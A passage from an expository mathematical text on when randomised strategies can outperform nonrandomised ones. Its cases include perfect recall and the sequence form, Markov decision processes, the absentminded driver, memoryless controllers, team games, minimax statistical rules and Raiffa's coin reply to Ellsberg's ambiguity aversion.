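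In any finite game, the vertices for a player with perfect recall are the nonrandomised plans, if we treat plans as the same when they differ only at information sets that they never allow play to reach. Suppose a strategy reaches an information set h with positive probability when the other players and chance allow it, and chooses a move a there with probability λ strictly between 0 and 1. We can form two new strategies by changing only the behaviour at h. The first always chooses a, and the second never chooses a but keeps the relative probabilities of the other moves. Each sequence contains at most one move from h, so its probability is affine in the distribution at h, and the original point is the average of the two new points with weights λ and 1 − λ. The new points differ in the probability of the sequence that ends with a at h, so the original point is not a vertex. Conversely, if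 all the sequence probabilities are 0 or 1, the point is a vertex for the same reason as a corner of the square.

A player has one sequence for each move at each information set, plus the empty one. In von Stengel's example, a simplified poker game that Kuhn studied, a player has 13 information sets with two moves at each, which gives 2¹³ = 8,192 nonrandomised plans but only 27 sequences. I. V. Romanovskii discovered this description in the early 1960s, and Daphne Koller, Nimrod Megiddo and von Stengel developed it independently in the 1990s. Von Stengel (1996), in *Efficient Computation of Behavior Strategies*, notes that its size grows linearly with the game tree, whereas the list of plans can grow exponentially. If the other players' strategies are fixed, finding a best reply means maximising a linear function over the polytope of sequence probabilities, which is a linear programme. Some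 vertex, and hence some nonrandomised plan, is always a solution.

### The set of outcome distributions

The argument also works in terms of complete plays. Fix the strategies of the other players, and let c(z) be the product of their probabilities and those of chance along a play z. If σ(z) is the player's own sequence of moves on that play, then the play has probability

P(z) = c(z) · x(σ(z)).

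This is linear in x, so the attainable outcome distributions form a compact convex polytope whose vertices all come from nonrandomised plans. Expected payoff, the sum of u(z)P(z) over all plays z, is affine on this polytope. With perfect recall, the premises of the extreme-point argument therefore hold for any finite sequence of decisions in a finite game.

To see how one behavioural strategy can produce an average of two outcome distributions, suppose that the player tosses a coin and uses δ₁ with probability λ and δ₂ with probability 1 − λ. If x₁ and x₂ are the sequence probabilities of the two strategies, the equivalent behavioural strategy at h is

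δ(a | h) = [λx₁(σ(h)) δ₁(a | h) + (1 − λ)x₂(σ(h)) δ₂(a | h)] / [λx₁(σ(h)) + (1 − λ)x₂(σ(h))].

The weights at h depend on how likely the player was to make the moves leading to h under each strategy. The player can apply this formula because those moves are the same at every point of h.

With infinitely many actions, the set remains convex under the corresponding assumption. *Convex Analysis in Decentralized Stochastic Control, Strategic Measures and Optimal Solutions* proves this for randomised policies in which each decision may depend on all earlier observations and actions. But compactness needs further assumptions. Suppose a player chooses a number a in [0,1], and a light then comes on if a is positive. The payoff is 1 − a if the light is on and 0 otherwise. Choosing a = 1/n gives a payoff that approaches 1 as n grows, but no strategy attains 1. The outcome distributions converge to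 one in which a = 0 and the light is on, which no strategy can produce. The payoff is continuous in a while the light is on, but the probability that the light comes on jumps at a = 0.

### Markov decision processes

A Markov decision process is the standard example of a sequential problem with perfect recall. Choosing action a in state s earns a reward r(s, a), and the next state is s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). The decision-maker remembers all earlier states and actions, and no opponent tries to predict the next action. With finitely many periods, states and actions, the tree is finite, so the sequence form is enough to prove that some nonrandomised plan is optimal.

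If the process never ends, we can discount the reward n periods ahead by βⁿ, where β is between 0 and 1. Let x(s, a) be the discounted version of the occupation measure, in which a period n steps ahead counts as βⁿ. If the process starts in state s with probability μ₀(s), these numbers satisfy one equation for each state s′:

Σₐ x(s′, a) = μ₀(s′) + β Σₛ,ₐ P(s′ | s, a) x(s, a).

The expected discounted reward is Σ r(s, a) x(s, a), which is linear in x. Dividing x(s, a) by the total for state s gives a policy that depends only on the current state and has the same x, so it has the same expected reward. Remembering earlier states and actions therefore brings no advantage here. The policy need not give each complete play the same probability as the original strategy. For instance, it cannot alternate strictly between two actions in the same state.

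If there are finitely many states and actions, and the process can start in any state, then every vertex corresponds to a deterministic policy. If a solution x has more positive entries than there are equations, we can change these entries in some direction without violating any equation. Small steps in that direction and its opposite keep the entries positive, so x is the midpoint of two other solutions and is not a vertex. There is one equation per state, so a vertex has at most as many positive entries as there are states. Each state has at least one positive entry, because the process can start there, so each has exactly one.

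For example, consider a machine that is either good or worn. A good machine earns 10 per period and is equally likely to be good or worn in the next. The owner of a worn machine can run it, which earns 3 and leaves it worn, or repair it, which earns nothing and makes it good for the next period. Let β = ½, and suppose that the machine starts out worn. If the owner repairs a worn machine with probability ρ each period, the expected discounted reward is

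(18 + 22ρ) / (3 + 2ρ).

The reward is 6 if the owner never repairs the machine, 8 if they always do, and 7.25 at ρ = ½, so it is not affine in ρ. Never repairing gives 2 discounted periods of running a worn machine, while always repairing gives 1.2 discounted periods of repair and 0.8 with a good machine. The possible values of x form the segment between these two points, and the reward is linear along it. The midpoint has a reward of 7 and corresponds to ρ = 0.375. As with absorbing processes, this differs from the average of the two policies, which is ρ = ½.

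We can also find the best policy by dynamic programming, which chooses a best action in each state, much as measurable selection does at each signal. Let V(s) be the highest expected discounted reward from state s. It satisfies Bellman's equation,

V(s) = maxₐ [r(s, a) + β Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)].

The machine problem has the solution V(good) = 16 and V(worn) = 8. Repairing a worn machine is worth ½ · 16 = 8, while running it for one period and acting optimally afterwards is worth 3 + ½ · 8 = 7. Randomising between the two gives a weighted average of 8 and 7, so the owner does best by always repairing a worn machine.

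## What if the decision-maker forgets, or several people share the decision?

With perfect recall, a lottery over plans is interchangeable with separate draws at each decision, by Kuhn's theorem. Without perfect recall, the two can have different values. The table gives the best result in three small problems. In the last row, this is the highest probability of winning that the partners can guarantee.

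| | No randomisation | A separate draw at each decision | One draw before play |
|---|---|---|---|
| A driver cannot tell two exits apart | 1 | 4/3 | 1 |
| Two partners try to coordinate | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Two partners try to coordinate while an opponent guesses their choice | 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

### The absentminded driver

Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, describe a driver who sits in a bar at night and plans the trip home. On the highway, the first exit leads to a disastrous area (payoff 0) and the second leads home (payoff 4). A driver who passes both has to spend the night in a motel (payoff 1). The exits look the same, and at either one the driver cannot remember whether it is the first or the second. Both exits therefore belong to one information set, which a single trip can pass through twice. Piccione and Rubinstein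 call this absentmindedness.

The driver has two nonrandomised strategies. "Always exit" has payoff 0 and "always continue" has payoff 1. Neither leads home, because that takes a different action at each exit. A mixed strategy selects one of these two plans at the bar, so its expected payoff is at most 1. With a behavioural strategy, the driver makes a new draw at each exit. If the probability of continuing is p, the expected payoff is

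U(p) = (1 − p)·0 + p(1 − p)·4 + p²·1 = 4p − 3p².

Tossing a coin at each exit gives 1.25. The maximum is at p = 2/3, where the expected payoff is 4/3.

Most of the premises of the extreme-point argument hold here. The strategy set [0,1] is compact and convex, its extreme points 0 and 1 are nonrandomised, and U is continuous. But U is not affine, since U(½) is 1.25 while the average of U(0) and U(1) is ½. In the two-signal example, each probability entered the sum only once, whereas here the driver uses the same p at both exits, which produces the term p².

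With perfect recall, we could make the objective linear by working with outcome distributions. Here the probabilities of the disastrous area, home and the motel are 1 − p, p − p² and p². The expected payoff is linear in these probabilities, but as p varies they trace an arc of a parabola, which is not a convex set. At the midpoint between the arc's two ends, the disastrous area and the motel each have probability ½. A mixed strategy can produce this distribution, but no behavioural strategy can. If we also allow lotteries over behavioural strategies, the set becomes the convex region between the arc and the line joining its ends. Every point of the arc is then an extreme point, and all except the two ends come from strategies that randomise.

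Whether randomisation helps an absentminded decision-maker depends on the payoff function. If the motel had payoff 4 and home had payoff 1, the driver would do best by always continuing. However, Piccione and Rubinstein prove that whenever a play can pass through an information set twice, randomisation is strictly better for some payoff function. They give payoff 1 to a single play that takes different actions at the two visits, which no nonrandomised strategy can produce, and payoff 0 to all others. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) gives an example of this kind, in which every nonrandomised strategy gives the driver payoff 0 and exiting with probability ½ gives an expected payoff of ¼.

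Piccione and Rubinstein use the driver mainly to raise a puzzle about carrying out a plan. With p = 2/3, the driver always reaches the first exit and reaches the second with probability 2/3, so over many trips 60% of their exit decisions are at the first exit. Suppose that the driver holds this belief on arriving at an exit and may choose a new p for the rest of the trip. The expected payoff is then

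0.6(4p − 3p²) + 0.4(p + 4(1 − p)) = 1.6 + 1.2p − 1.8p²,

which is largest at p = 1/3. The driver now prefers a different plan, although they always expected to reach an exit and their preferences are the same. The only plan that survives this kind of review is p = 4/9, which has an expected payoff of only about 1.19 at the bar.

This calculation assumes that the new p would also apply at the other exit. If the driver takes their behaviour at the other exit as fixed at 2/3, exiting and continuing both have an expected payoff of 1.6, so the driver has no reason to abandon the plan. Aumann, Hart and Perry, in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, reply that the considerations at the planning and action stages differ, but without paradox or inconsistency. The unique optimum at the planning stage is randomised, with p = 2/3, so the theorem for a single decision does not extend to this problem.

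### Controllers without memory

The same difficulty arises in partially observed Markov decision processes, where the controller may see the same observation in several states. A memoryless policy chooses the action from the current observation alone. If the policy is the same in every period, a controller that sees an observation again is in the driver's position.

Montúfar, Ghazi-Zahedi and Ay (2015), in *Geometry and Determinism of Optimal Stationary Control*, give an example in which all states look the same. Each state has one right action, which earns 1 and moves the system to a random state. Any other action earns −1 and leaves the state unchanged. A deterministic memoryless policy therefore always takes the same action. The system eventually enters a state where this action is wrong and stays there, so the long-run average reward is −1. The best memoryless policy chooses all actions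 with equal probability. With two states, it is right half the time and earns 0 on average.

A controller with a clock can do better still without randomising. With two states, it can alternate between the two actions, so that if the first attempt in a state is wrong, the second is right. On average, a stay in a state then lasts 1.5 periods and earns ½, so the average reward is 1/3 per period.

If the controller sees the state, the possible long-run joint distributions of state and action form a polytope whose extreme points correspond to deterministic policies. A memoryless policy must use the same distribution of actions in states that look the same, and the set of joint distributions is then generally no longer convex. *Solving infinite-horizon POMDPs with memoryless stochastic policies in state-action space* (2022) formulates the problem as optimising a linear objective under polynomial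 constraints, which generalises the linear programme for fully observed processes.

Montúfar and colleagues also bound how much randomisation is needed. They divide the nonconvex set into convex pieces by fixing the action distributions at the ambiguous observations, those that can come from more than one state. On each piece the objective is linear, so it reaches its maximum at an extreme point. With k ambiguous observations and m actions, some optimal memoryless policy is a weighted average of at most k(m − 1) + 1 deterministic ones. Their maze example has four actions and ten observations, two of them ambiguous, so the bound is 7, compared with 31 for an arbitrary memoryless policy. If no observation is ambiguous, the bound is 1 and some optimal policy is deterministic. For general problems the bound cannot be improved.

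### Forgetting without absentmindedness

A player can forget things without ever meeting the same information set twice. For example, a player might choose between A and B, forget the choice, and then choose between G and H. In any finite problem of this kind, for every behavioural strategy there is a nonrandomised strategy with at least as high an expected payoff. Piccione and Rubinstein credit the result to a 1957 paper by Isbell and give a short proof.

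Fix the behaviour at every information set except one, h. Each play passes through h at most once, so its probability contains at most one factor from the distribution at h. The expected payoff is therefore

U(δ) = g₀ + Σₐ δ(a | h) gₐ,

where the numbers g₀ and gₐ depend only on chance, the payoffs and the behaviour elsewhere. Putting all the probability at h on an action with the highest gₐ cannot lower the expected payoff. We then recalculate these numbers for the next information set and do the same there. After finitely many steps, the strategy no longer randomises.

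For example, suppose that a player chooses 0 or 1, forgets the choice, and chooses 0 or 1 again. The payoff is 3 if both choices are 1, 2 if both are 0, and 0 otherwise. If p and q are the probabilities of choosing 1, then

U(p, q) = 3pq + 2(1 − p)(1 − q).

The expected payoff at (½, ½) is 1.25. The first choice should be changed to 1, because 3q = 1.5 is more than 2(1 − q) = 1. The second choice should then also be 1, which gives a payoff of 3. The expected payoff at (0.3, 0.3) is also 1.25, but the same procedure leads from there to 0 for both choices and a payoff of 2. Changing either choice alone would then reduce the payoff to 0, so the procedure stops at a strategy that is not optimal. We therefore start from an optimal behavioural strategy to show that some optimum is nonrandomised. An optimal behavioural strategy exists because the square is compact and U is continuous.

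*Memoryless Policy Iteration for Episodic POMDPs* (van Zuijlen and Antunes, 2025) applies a similar procedure to partially observed processes with a fixed number of periods. The memoryless policies may use a different rule in each period, so the controller never meets the same combination of period and observation twice. Randomisation therefore has no advantage, unlike in the example with one fixed rule for all periods. The algorithm improves the rule for one period at a time. The expected total reward never falls, but the algorithm may stop at a local optimum.

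The result also follows from the half of Kuhn's theorem that still holds here. Every behavioural strategy has an equivalent mixed strategy, and no mixed strategy has a higher expected payoff than the best nonrandomised one.

Finding the best nonrandomised strategy can still be hard. Gimbert, Paul and Srivathsan (2025), in *Simplifying imperfect recall games*, note that the one-player problem is NP-hard even without absentmindedness, so a fast general algorithm is unlikely. They can solve some cases in polynomial time by reordering the actions. According to *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026), because a nonrandomised optimum exists, one can also use mixed-integer programming, which optimises over both whole-number and continuous variables.

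### Teams with a common payoff

Piccione and Rubinstein report that Isbell also interpreted the forgetful decision-maker as an organisation whose members have the same interests and act in different situations, but cannot tell each other everything they know. If each member acts at most once, the organisation is a decision-maker who may forget but is not absentminded. The player who forgets a first choice of 0 or 1 is then equivalent to two partners who choose separately.

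*Convex Analysis in Decentralized Stochastic Control, Strategic Measures and Optimal Solutions*, by Serdar Yüksel and Naci Saldi, extends the analysis to teams with general observations and actions. A team is static if no member's action affects what another member observes, and dynamic otherwise. Yüksel and Saldi study the joint distributions of observations, actions and the relevant state of the world that a team can produce.

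In the partners' problem nobody observes anything, so a joint distribution consists of the probabilities of the four pairs (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1). These distributions form a tetrahedron whose four vertices are the deterministic team strategies. If the partners randomise independently, they can reach only a curved surface inside the tetrahedron. This surface contains the vertices (0,0) and (1,1) but not their midpoint, where each partner's choice is random but the two always agree. With a shared random draw, they can reach the whole tetrahedron. Expected payoff is linear on the tetrahedron and reaches its maximum of 3 at the vertex (1,1).

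Yüksel and Saldi prove the same for static teams. The set of team strategies is generally nonconvex if the members randomise independently but convex if they share a random draw, and the extreme points of the convex set are the deterministic team strategies. A deterministic strategy is therefore optimal whenever an optimum exists. For dynamic teams, they prove that private randomisation does not help.

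One step in their proof needs an addition. To show that a shared lottery over different joint distributions is not extreme, they divide the possible values of the draw into two groups and write the overall distribution as an average of one distribution for each group. This works only if the two distributions differ. Suppose the draw has four equally likely values, which prescribe (0,0), (1,1), (0,0) and (1,1). Grouping the first two and the last two gives the same distribution twice. But there is always a division that gives two different distributions. If every division gave two equal distributions, almost every value of the draw would lead to the same joint distribution, and the team could produce it with a deterministic strategy.

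As with a single decision, we can fix all the random draws, private or shared, in advance so that the resulting deterministic strategy does at least as well as the average over the draws. This proof that deterministic strategies are optimal doesn't need extreme points, compactness or convexity, and it also covers dynamic teams. It fails for the absentminded driver because fixing the draws can make him continue at the first exit and turn off at the second, which no nonrandomised strategy can do.

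Yüksel and Saldi also state that if the distribution of the shared draw is fixed in advance and members may add private randomisation, the set is still not convex. This is true if the shared draw is a single toss of a fair coin. The partners then cannot choose (0,0) with probability 1/3 and (1,1) with probability 2/3, because to be certain of matching they must each fix an action for each side of the coin, so (0,0) can only have probability 0, 1/2 or 1. But the set is convex if the shared draw is a uniform random number r between 0 and 1. To use one strategy with probability λ and another with probability 1 − λ, the team can follow the first if r < λ, using r/λ as its new random number, and otherwise follow the second, using (r − λ)/(1 − λ). Deterministic strategies remain optimal in either case.

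Yüksel and Saldi point out that a shared draw cannot produce every joint distribution satisfying the condition that each member's action, given all the observations, depends only on that member's own observation. Suppose that two partners each see a random bit and each choose a bit. They win if their choices differ when both see 1 and agree otherwise. A deterministic strategy wins for at most three of the four pairs of observations, so the partners win with probability at most ¾, with or without a shared draw. Under another joint distribution, they always win and each partner's choice is a fair coin toss for every pair of observations. This distribution meets the condition, but no lottery over deterministic strategies can produce it.

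### A team against an opponent

Suppose now that the two partners each choose a bit while an opponent tries to guess their choice. The partners win if their bits agree and the guess is wrong. The opponent knows their strategy but not the results of any random draws they make. If the partners do not randomise, the opponent always guesses correctly, so they never win.

Let the partners choose 1 independently with probabilities p and q. If the opponent guesses 0, the partners win with probability pq, and if the opponent guesses 1, they win with probability (1 − p)(1 − q). The product of these probabilities is p(1 − p) · q(1 − q), which is at most 1/16, so the smaller of them is at most ¼. If each partner tosses a fair coin, both probabilities equal ¼. With one shared coin toss, the partners always agree and the opponent guesses wrong half the time, so the partners win with probability ½. They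 cannot guarantee more, because the opponent can guess at random.

*Correlated strategies and team coordination* (Farina, 2021) analyses an equivalent game with pennies and explains how partners can share a random draw without communicating during play. Before the game, they write several joint plans, put each in an envelope and pick an envelope at random. If they cannot meet again before playing, they can use a common clock to seed a random number generator. Farina mentions bridge and colluding poker players as examples.

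Against any fixed strategy of the opponent, the partners do not need to randomise. If the opponent tosses a fair coin, for instance, always choosing 1 wins with probability ½. But the probability they can guarantee is the smaller of two payoffs, and this worst-case objective is not affine. With independent draws, the order of commitment also matters. The partners can win with probability ½ if the opponent commits first, but they can guarantee only ¼ if they commit first. If the partners share a draw, the minimax theorem holds and the order makes no difference.

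This loss can be much larger in other games. Basilico, Celli and colleagues (2016), in *Team-maxmin equilibrium*, consider a team of n − 1 players and an opponent, each with m actions, in which the team wins 1 if all n players choose the same action. With a shared draw, the team can guarantee 1/m. With independent draws, it can guarantee only 1/mⁿ⁻¹, which is lower by a factor of mⁿ⁻². For four team members and ten actions, the values are 0.1 and 0.0001.

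Basilico and colleagues prove that no game of this size with payoffs between 0 and 1 has a larger ratio. Suppose one member chooses each action as often as in the best shared lottery, and every other member chooses uniformly among the actions they use in that lottery. Each combination of actions then has at least 1/mⁿ⁻² of its original probability. Since no payoff is negative, the team keeps at least this fraction of its guaranteed payoff.

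Independent randomisation can also require irrational probabilities. In an example that Basilico and colleagues correct from earlier work, two team members choose their first actions with probabilities s₁ and s₂. They can guarantee the smaller of s₁s₂ and 2(1 − s₁)(1 − s₂). The best choice is s₁ = s₂ = 2 − √2, which guarantees 6 − 4√2 ≈ 0.34. With a shared draw, they would both take their first actions together with probability 2/3 and guarantee 2/3. A linear programme with rational data has a rational optimal value if it has an optimum, so no such programme can describe the independent problem exactly.

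Von Stengel and Koller showed in 1997 that any independent team strategy with the highest guaranteed payoff belongs to an equilibrium, and that no other equilibrium gives the team a higher payoff (summarised in *Correlated vs. Uncorrelated Randomness in Adversarial Congestion Team Games*, 2023).

### When small differences carry information

With infinitely many signals or actions, a team may have no optimal strategy. One reason is that the joint distributions it can produce may not form a compact set. Yüksel and Saldi show this with two members who see the same signal t, uniform on [0,1], and both follow the alternating rule rₙ. As n grows, each member's action approaches a fair coin toss independent of t, but the two actions agree for every n and also in the limit. Members who toss separate fair coins after seeing t agree only half the time. The limit therefore requires a shared coin, so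 the set of distributions from independent randomisation is not closed.

A similar problem can arise when a later decision depends on an observation of an earlier, continuous choice. *Sequential Equilibria in a Class of Infinite Extensive Form Games* (Greinecker, Meier and Podczeck, 2026) describes a game that we can turn into a one-person decision problem by replacing the opponent with a coin toss. Ann chooses a number a in [0,1], while a fair coin sets b to 0 or 1. Ann then sees the product ab and guesses b. Her loss is a, plus 1 if the guess is wrong.

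If a is positive, Ann can work out b from the product and always guess correctly, at a cost of a. If a = 0, the product is always 0 and the expected cost is at least ½. Ann can therefore get as close to a cost of 0 as she likes, but no strategy reaches it, randomised or not. She has perfect recall, and both the cost and the product vary continuously with her choices, but the information in the product disappears abruptly at a = 0. In the original game, an opponent chooses b and gains when Ann guesses wrong, and no equilibrium exists.

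Another of their examples becomes a team problem if both players receive the first player's payoff. Ann learns t, which is −1 or 1 with equal probability, and chooses a number a in [−1,1]. Bob sees only a and chooses b, which is −1 or 1. The payoff is −|t − b + a|. If Ann chooses t/n and Bob chooses the sign of her number, the payoff is −1/n. A payoff of 0 would require a = 0 and b = t for both values of t, but Bob can't learn t if Ann always chooses 0. In the limit of these strategies, Bob's choice still matches t although Ann's number is always 0. Greinecker and colleagues call this effect *strategic entanglement*, a term they take from Roger Myerson and Philip Reny.

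They exclude such cases by requiring signals to be noisy. Given the earlier actions, each signal must have a density with respect to a fixed probability distribution. The density must vary continuously with those actions and have an integrable bound. These conditions hold, for example, if Bob sees Ann's number plus a normally distributed error. When her number is close to 0, its sign has almost no effect on the distribution of what he sees.

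Let g(a, s) be the density of Bob's signal s, when Ann takes action a, with respect to a fixed distribution Q. We can draw s from Q, whatever Ann does, and multiply the payoff by g(a, s). The expected payoff stays the same, but the team is now static and its members have independent signals. Hans Witsenhausen introduced this method, which Yüksel and Saldi call *static reduction*. Each member's strategies then form a compact set in the narrow topology, and expected payoff is continuous in both strategies together, so an optimal pair exists. We can replace each member's strategy in turn with a nonrandomised rule, without lowering the expected payoff, by applying the single-decision theorem with the other member's strategy held fixed.

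The condition fails if Bob sees Ann's number exactly and she may choose any number in an interval. The fixed distribution would then have to give positive probability to every number in the interval, but a probability distribution can do this for at most countably many numbers.

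## What if the objective is a worst case or otherwise not linear?

Expected payoff is affine, but a decision-maker may care about something else, such as the worst possible result. If the objective is convex, Bauer's principle still gives an optimal extreme point, so some optimal strategy is nonrandomised. A concave objective, however, may be largest at a strategy that randomises.

With finitely many signals and actions, some nonrandomised strategy is optimal if the objective to be maximised is quasiconvex, meaning that its value at a weighted average of two points never exceeds the larger of its values at those points. Every strategy is a weighted average of finitely many nonrandomised rules, so one of those rules does at least as well. The reward in the machine example is quasiconvex in the repair probability ρ, so it is largest at an endpoint.

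Some objectives reward randomising. Suppose the decision-maker receives the payoff plus the entropy −Σₐ pₐ ln pₐ of the action distribution. The best strategy gives each action a probability proportional to exp(u(a, t)), so it always randomises. At signal 1 of the two-signal example, where the payoff is 3 for A and 1 for B, it chooses A with probability 0.88.

### Guessing an unknown bit

A decision-maker guesses a bit, which is 0 or 1, and receives 1 for a correct guess and 0 otherwise. If they guess 1 with probability p, the expected payoff is p when the bit is 1 and 1 − p when it is 0. The payoff they can guarantee is therefore

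min(p, 1 − p).

This objective is 0 at both nonrandomised strategies and ½ for a fair coin. The strategy set is compact and convex, its extreme points do not randomise, and the objective is continuous, so the only missing condition is that the objective be affine. The example does not require an opponent, because the decision-maker may be unwilling to assign a probability to the bit.

Now suppose that a friend who knows p, but not the guess, sets the bit to help the guesser. The expected payoff becomes max(p, 1 − p), which is convex. It equals 1 at both nonrandomised strategies and ½ at p = ½.

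A minimum of affine functions is always concave. For each possible state θ of the world, let U_θ be the expected payoff in that state. For any two strategies δ and δ′,

min_θ [λU_θ(δ) + (1 − λ)U_θ(δ′)] ≥ λ min_θ U_θ(δ) + (1 − λ) min_θ U_θ(δ′),

because on the right each strategy meets its own worst state, while on the left both meet the same one. If no state is worst for both, the inequality is strict for λ strictly between 0 and 1. An optimum still exists under the earlier conditions on each U_θ, since a minimum of upper semicontinuous functions is upper semicontinuous.

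With k states, and finitely many signals and actions, some lottery over at most k nonrandomised rules achieves the highest guaranteed payoff. Each strategy produces a list of k expected payoffs, and these lists form a convex set of dimension at most k. Some list that achieves the highest guaranteed payoff lies in a face of dimension at most k − 1. By the Minkowski–Carathéodory theorem, this list is a weighted average of at most k extreme lists, each of which comes from a nonrandomised rule.

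### Minimax rules in statistics

Abraham Wald brought the worst-case criterion from game theory into statistics. A minimax rule makes the largest risk over all states as small as possible. Recall the inspector whose test detects a defective machine with probability 0.9 and never gives a false alarm. After an alarm the inspector should reject. After no alarm there are several possibilities:

| After no alarm | Risk if sound | Risk if defective | Larger risk |
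|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Reject with probability 1/11 | 0.091 | 0.091 | 0.091 |
| Reject | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The minimax rule is the randomised one in the middle. The improvement on "accept" is small, but no nonrandomised rule achieves it. (If the test gave a reading with an atomless distribution in each state, the inspector could do without the random number.)

Suppose an inspector believes the machine is defective with probability 10/11. All three rules then have an average risk of 1/11. The minimax rule is a Bayes rule for this prior, but it ties with two nonrandomised rules, so this inspector has no reason to randomise. Randomising helps only someone who wants a guarantee in both states.

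### The Bayesian argument against randomising

A Bayesian maximises expected payoff under a single prior over the states. This expected payoff is an average of the affine functions U_θ, so it is affine too. Kasy (2016), in *Why Experimenters Might Not Always Want to Randomize*, argues that a random device gives no information about the state and does not enter the loss, so the risk of a randomised procedure is just an average of the risks of nonrandomised ones.

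Kasy applies this to experiments. Four people have values 0, 1, 2 and 3 on some characteristic that the experimenter has already measured. Each person's outcome equals that value, plus 1 if they receive the treatment, plus noise with variance 1. The experimenter estimates the effect of the treatment by the difference between the two groups' average outcomes. The error depends on which assignments the experimenter may draw:

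| Possible assignments, all equally likely | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Any with at least one person in each group | 3.2 |
| Two people in each group | 2.7 |
| One of {0, 1} and one of {2, 3} treated | 1.5 |
| Either {1, 2} or {0, 3} treated | 1.0 |

Treating the people with values 2 and 3 gives an error of 5, because the groups then differ by 2 on average before treatment. Each row of the table excludes some bad assignments. The last row leaves two assignments that tie, so choosing between them by coin toss does no harm. Kasy adds that such a toss might help if someone could manipulate the measured characteristics.

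The statistician Leonard Savage, whose axioms for rational choice lead to maximising expected utility under a single prior, was uneasy about this conclusion. *Randomization in a Bayesian Perspective* (Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld, 1999) quotes his 1961 remark that it "does not sound right; and it is not right". A year later he suggested that randomisation might be needed because people are imperfect and because more than one person is involved in an investigation.

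### Raiffa's reply to Ellsberg

Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, argued that many reasonable people do not follow Savage's axioms and do not wish to. In one of his examples, one urn contains 50 red and 50 black balls, and another contains 100 red and black balls in an unknown ratio. Many people prefer to bet on the urn with the known ratio, whichever colour they bet on. No prior fits these choices, because red and black would both need a probability below ½ in the unknown urn. Economists call this preference for known probabilities ambiguity aversion.

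Howard Raiffa replied in the same year that a coin removes the problem. Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang (2023), in *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion*, use a version in which the coin is strictly better. One urn contains 49 white and 51 red balls, so a bet on white wins with probability 0.49. The other contains 100 green and yellow balls in an unknown ratio. Raiffa's strategy is to toss a fair coin and bet on green after heads and yellow after tails:

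| | Green ball | Yellow ball |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, bet on green | Win | Lose |
| Tails, bet on yellow | Lose | Win |

Each column contains one win and one loss, so the strategy wins with probability ½ whichever ball comes out. But each row is a bet with an unknown probability of winning. After heads the decision-maker has a bet on green, and after tails a bet on yellow.

Suppose the decision-maker thinks the probability of green is somewhere between 0.3 and 0.7 and values each bet at its lowest expected payoff, as in the maxmin expected utility model of Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler. A bet on either colour is then worth 0.3. The coin is worth 0.5 by columns and 0.3 by rows, so it beats the bet on white only by columns.

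### Is the bad state fixed before or after the coin lands?

For a lottery Λ over nonrandomised rules f, the two readings correspond to two objectives:

V(Λ) = min_θ Σ_f Λ(f) U_θ(f) and W(Λ) = Σ_f Λ(f) min_θ U_θ(f).

V is the right objective if the unfavourable state cannot depend on how the coin lands, and W is the right one if it can. V is concave and never smaller than W, so randomising may help under V. Under W, which is affine in Λ, some nonrandomised rule is always optimal. In the bit-guessing problem, a fair coin gives V = ½ but W = 0.

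Kasy's theorem also covers "minimax risk". This does not contradict the inspector example because Kasy, as in W, takes the worst case separately for each assignment the experimenter may draw. Banerjee, Chassang and colleagues (2020) point out in *A Theory of Experimenters* that this amounts to letting nature see the draw before choosing a prior, which makes randomisation useless.

For a real urn, V seems the better description. In the reading by rows, green has probability 0.3 after heads and 0.7 after tails, but the coin cannot change the contents of the urn, even if someone draws the ball after the toss.

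The decision-maker must also be able to stick to the result of the toss. After heads, they hold a bet on green that they value at only 0.3 and would rather toss again or switch to white. Saito (2014) reports in *Preferences for Flexibility and Randomization under Uncertainty* that Jürgen Eichberger, Simon Grant and David Kelsey showed that a dynamically consistent agent has no preference for randomisation. Saito also notes that Ellsberg fixed the colour when he asked people to choose between urns, so they could not have used Raiffa's coin. If a decision-maker can both randomise and commit, the conflict with Savage largely disappears. Kuzmics and colleagues cite a result, based on Wald's work, that such an ambiguity-averse person's choices are always consistent with expected utility under some prior. The inspector's minimax rule, for example, is optimal for the prior 10/11.

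### Preferences about randomisation itself

Recent models allow attitudes between V and W, or even a dislike of randomising. Saito's formula gives weight κ to the value by columns and 1 − κ to the value by rows, where κ measures how far the person believes that the toss removes the uncertainty. In the urn example, the coin is worth 0.3 + 0.2κ, which exceeds 0.49 only if κ is above 0.95.

*Randomization and Ambiguity Aversion* (Ke and Zhang, 2020) instead divides nature's choice into two stages. Nature chooses a set of priors before the decision-maker moves and one prior from that set afterwards. Suppose the possible sets are "green has probability 0.3 to 0.5" and "green has probability 0.5 to 0.7". Under the first set, the bet on green is worth 0.3 and the bet on yellow 0.5, and under the second the values are reversed. The coin is worth 0.4 in either case, so it removes half of the loss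 from ambiguity.

In *Randomization and ambiguity perception* (Akita and Nakamura, 2025), the decision-maker dislikes a draw that takes place before the state is known. One example involves bets on the temperature in Athens and in Beijing. A coin toss between the two bets offers no protection, since one uncertain bet always remains, and it adds a second city to think about. The model values a lottery P over bets f at

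max_M [Σ_f P(f) · (lowest expected utility of f over the priors in M) − c(M)],

where M is a set of priors and c(M) is the mental cost of narrowing one's beliefs down to M.

Suppose that each bet has a lowest winning probability of 0.3, and that thinking about a city raises this probability to 0.5 for its bet but reduces the payoff by 0.1. A single bet is then worth 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. A coin toss between the bets is worth 0.3, whether the decision-maker thinks about neither city, one or both. In general, the value of a lottery over finitely many bets is a maximum of affine functions of the lottery's probabilities, and is therefore convex. Some single bet is therefore at least as good as any lottery over them.

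### Do people take the coin?

Kuzmics and colleagues offered students $10 for a correct bet in the version with 49 white balls. Some groups could also choose Raiffa's coin. A fellow student drew the balls before tossing the coin, so the colours were already fixed, and the subject was committed to the result. Some subjects first watched a video that explained the coin bet by ball colour, some watched one that explained it by heads and tails, and some watched both. Each group had between 44 and 60 subjects.

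| | White, coin not offered | White, coin offered | Coin, when offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| No video | 45% | 37% | 26% |
| Both videos | 58% | 23% | 55% |

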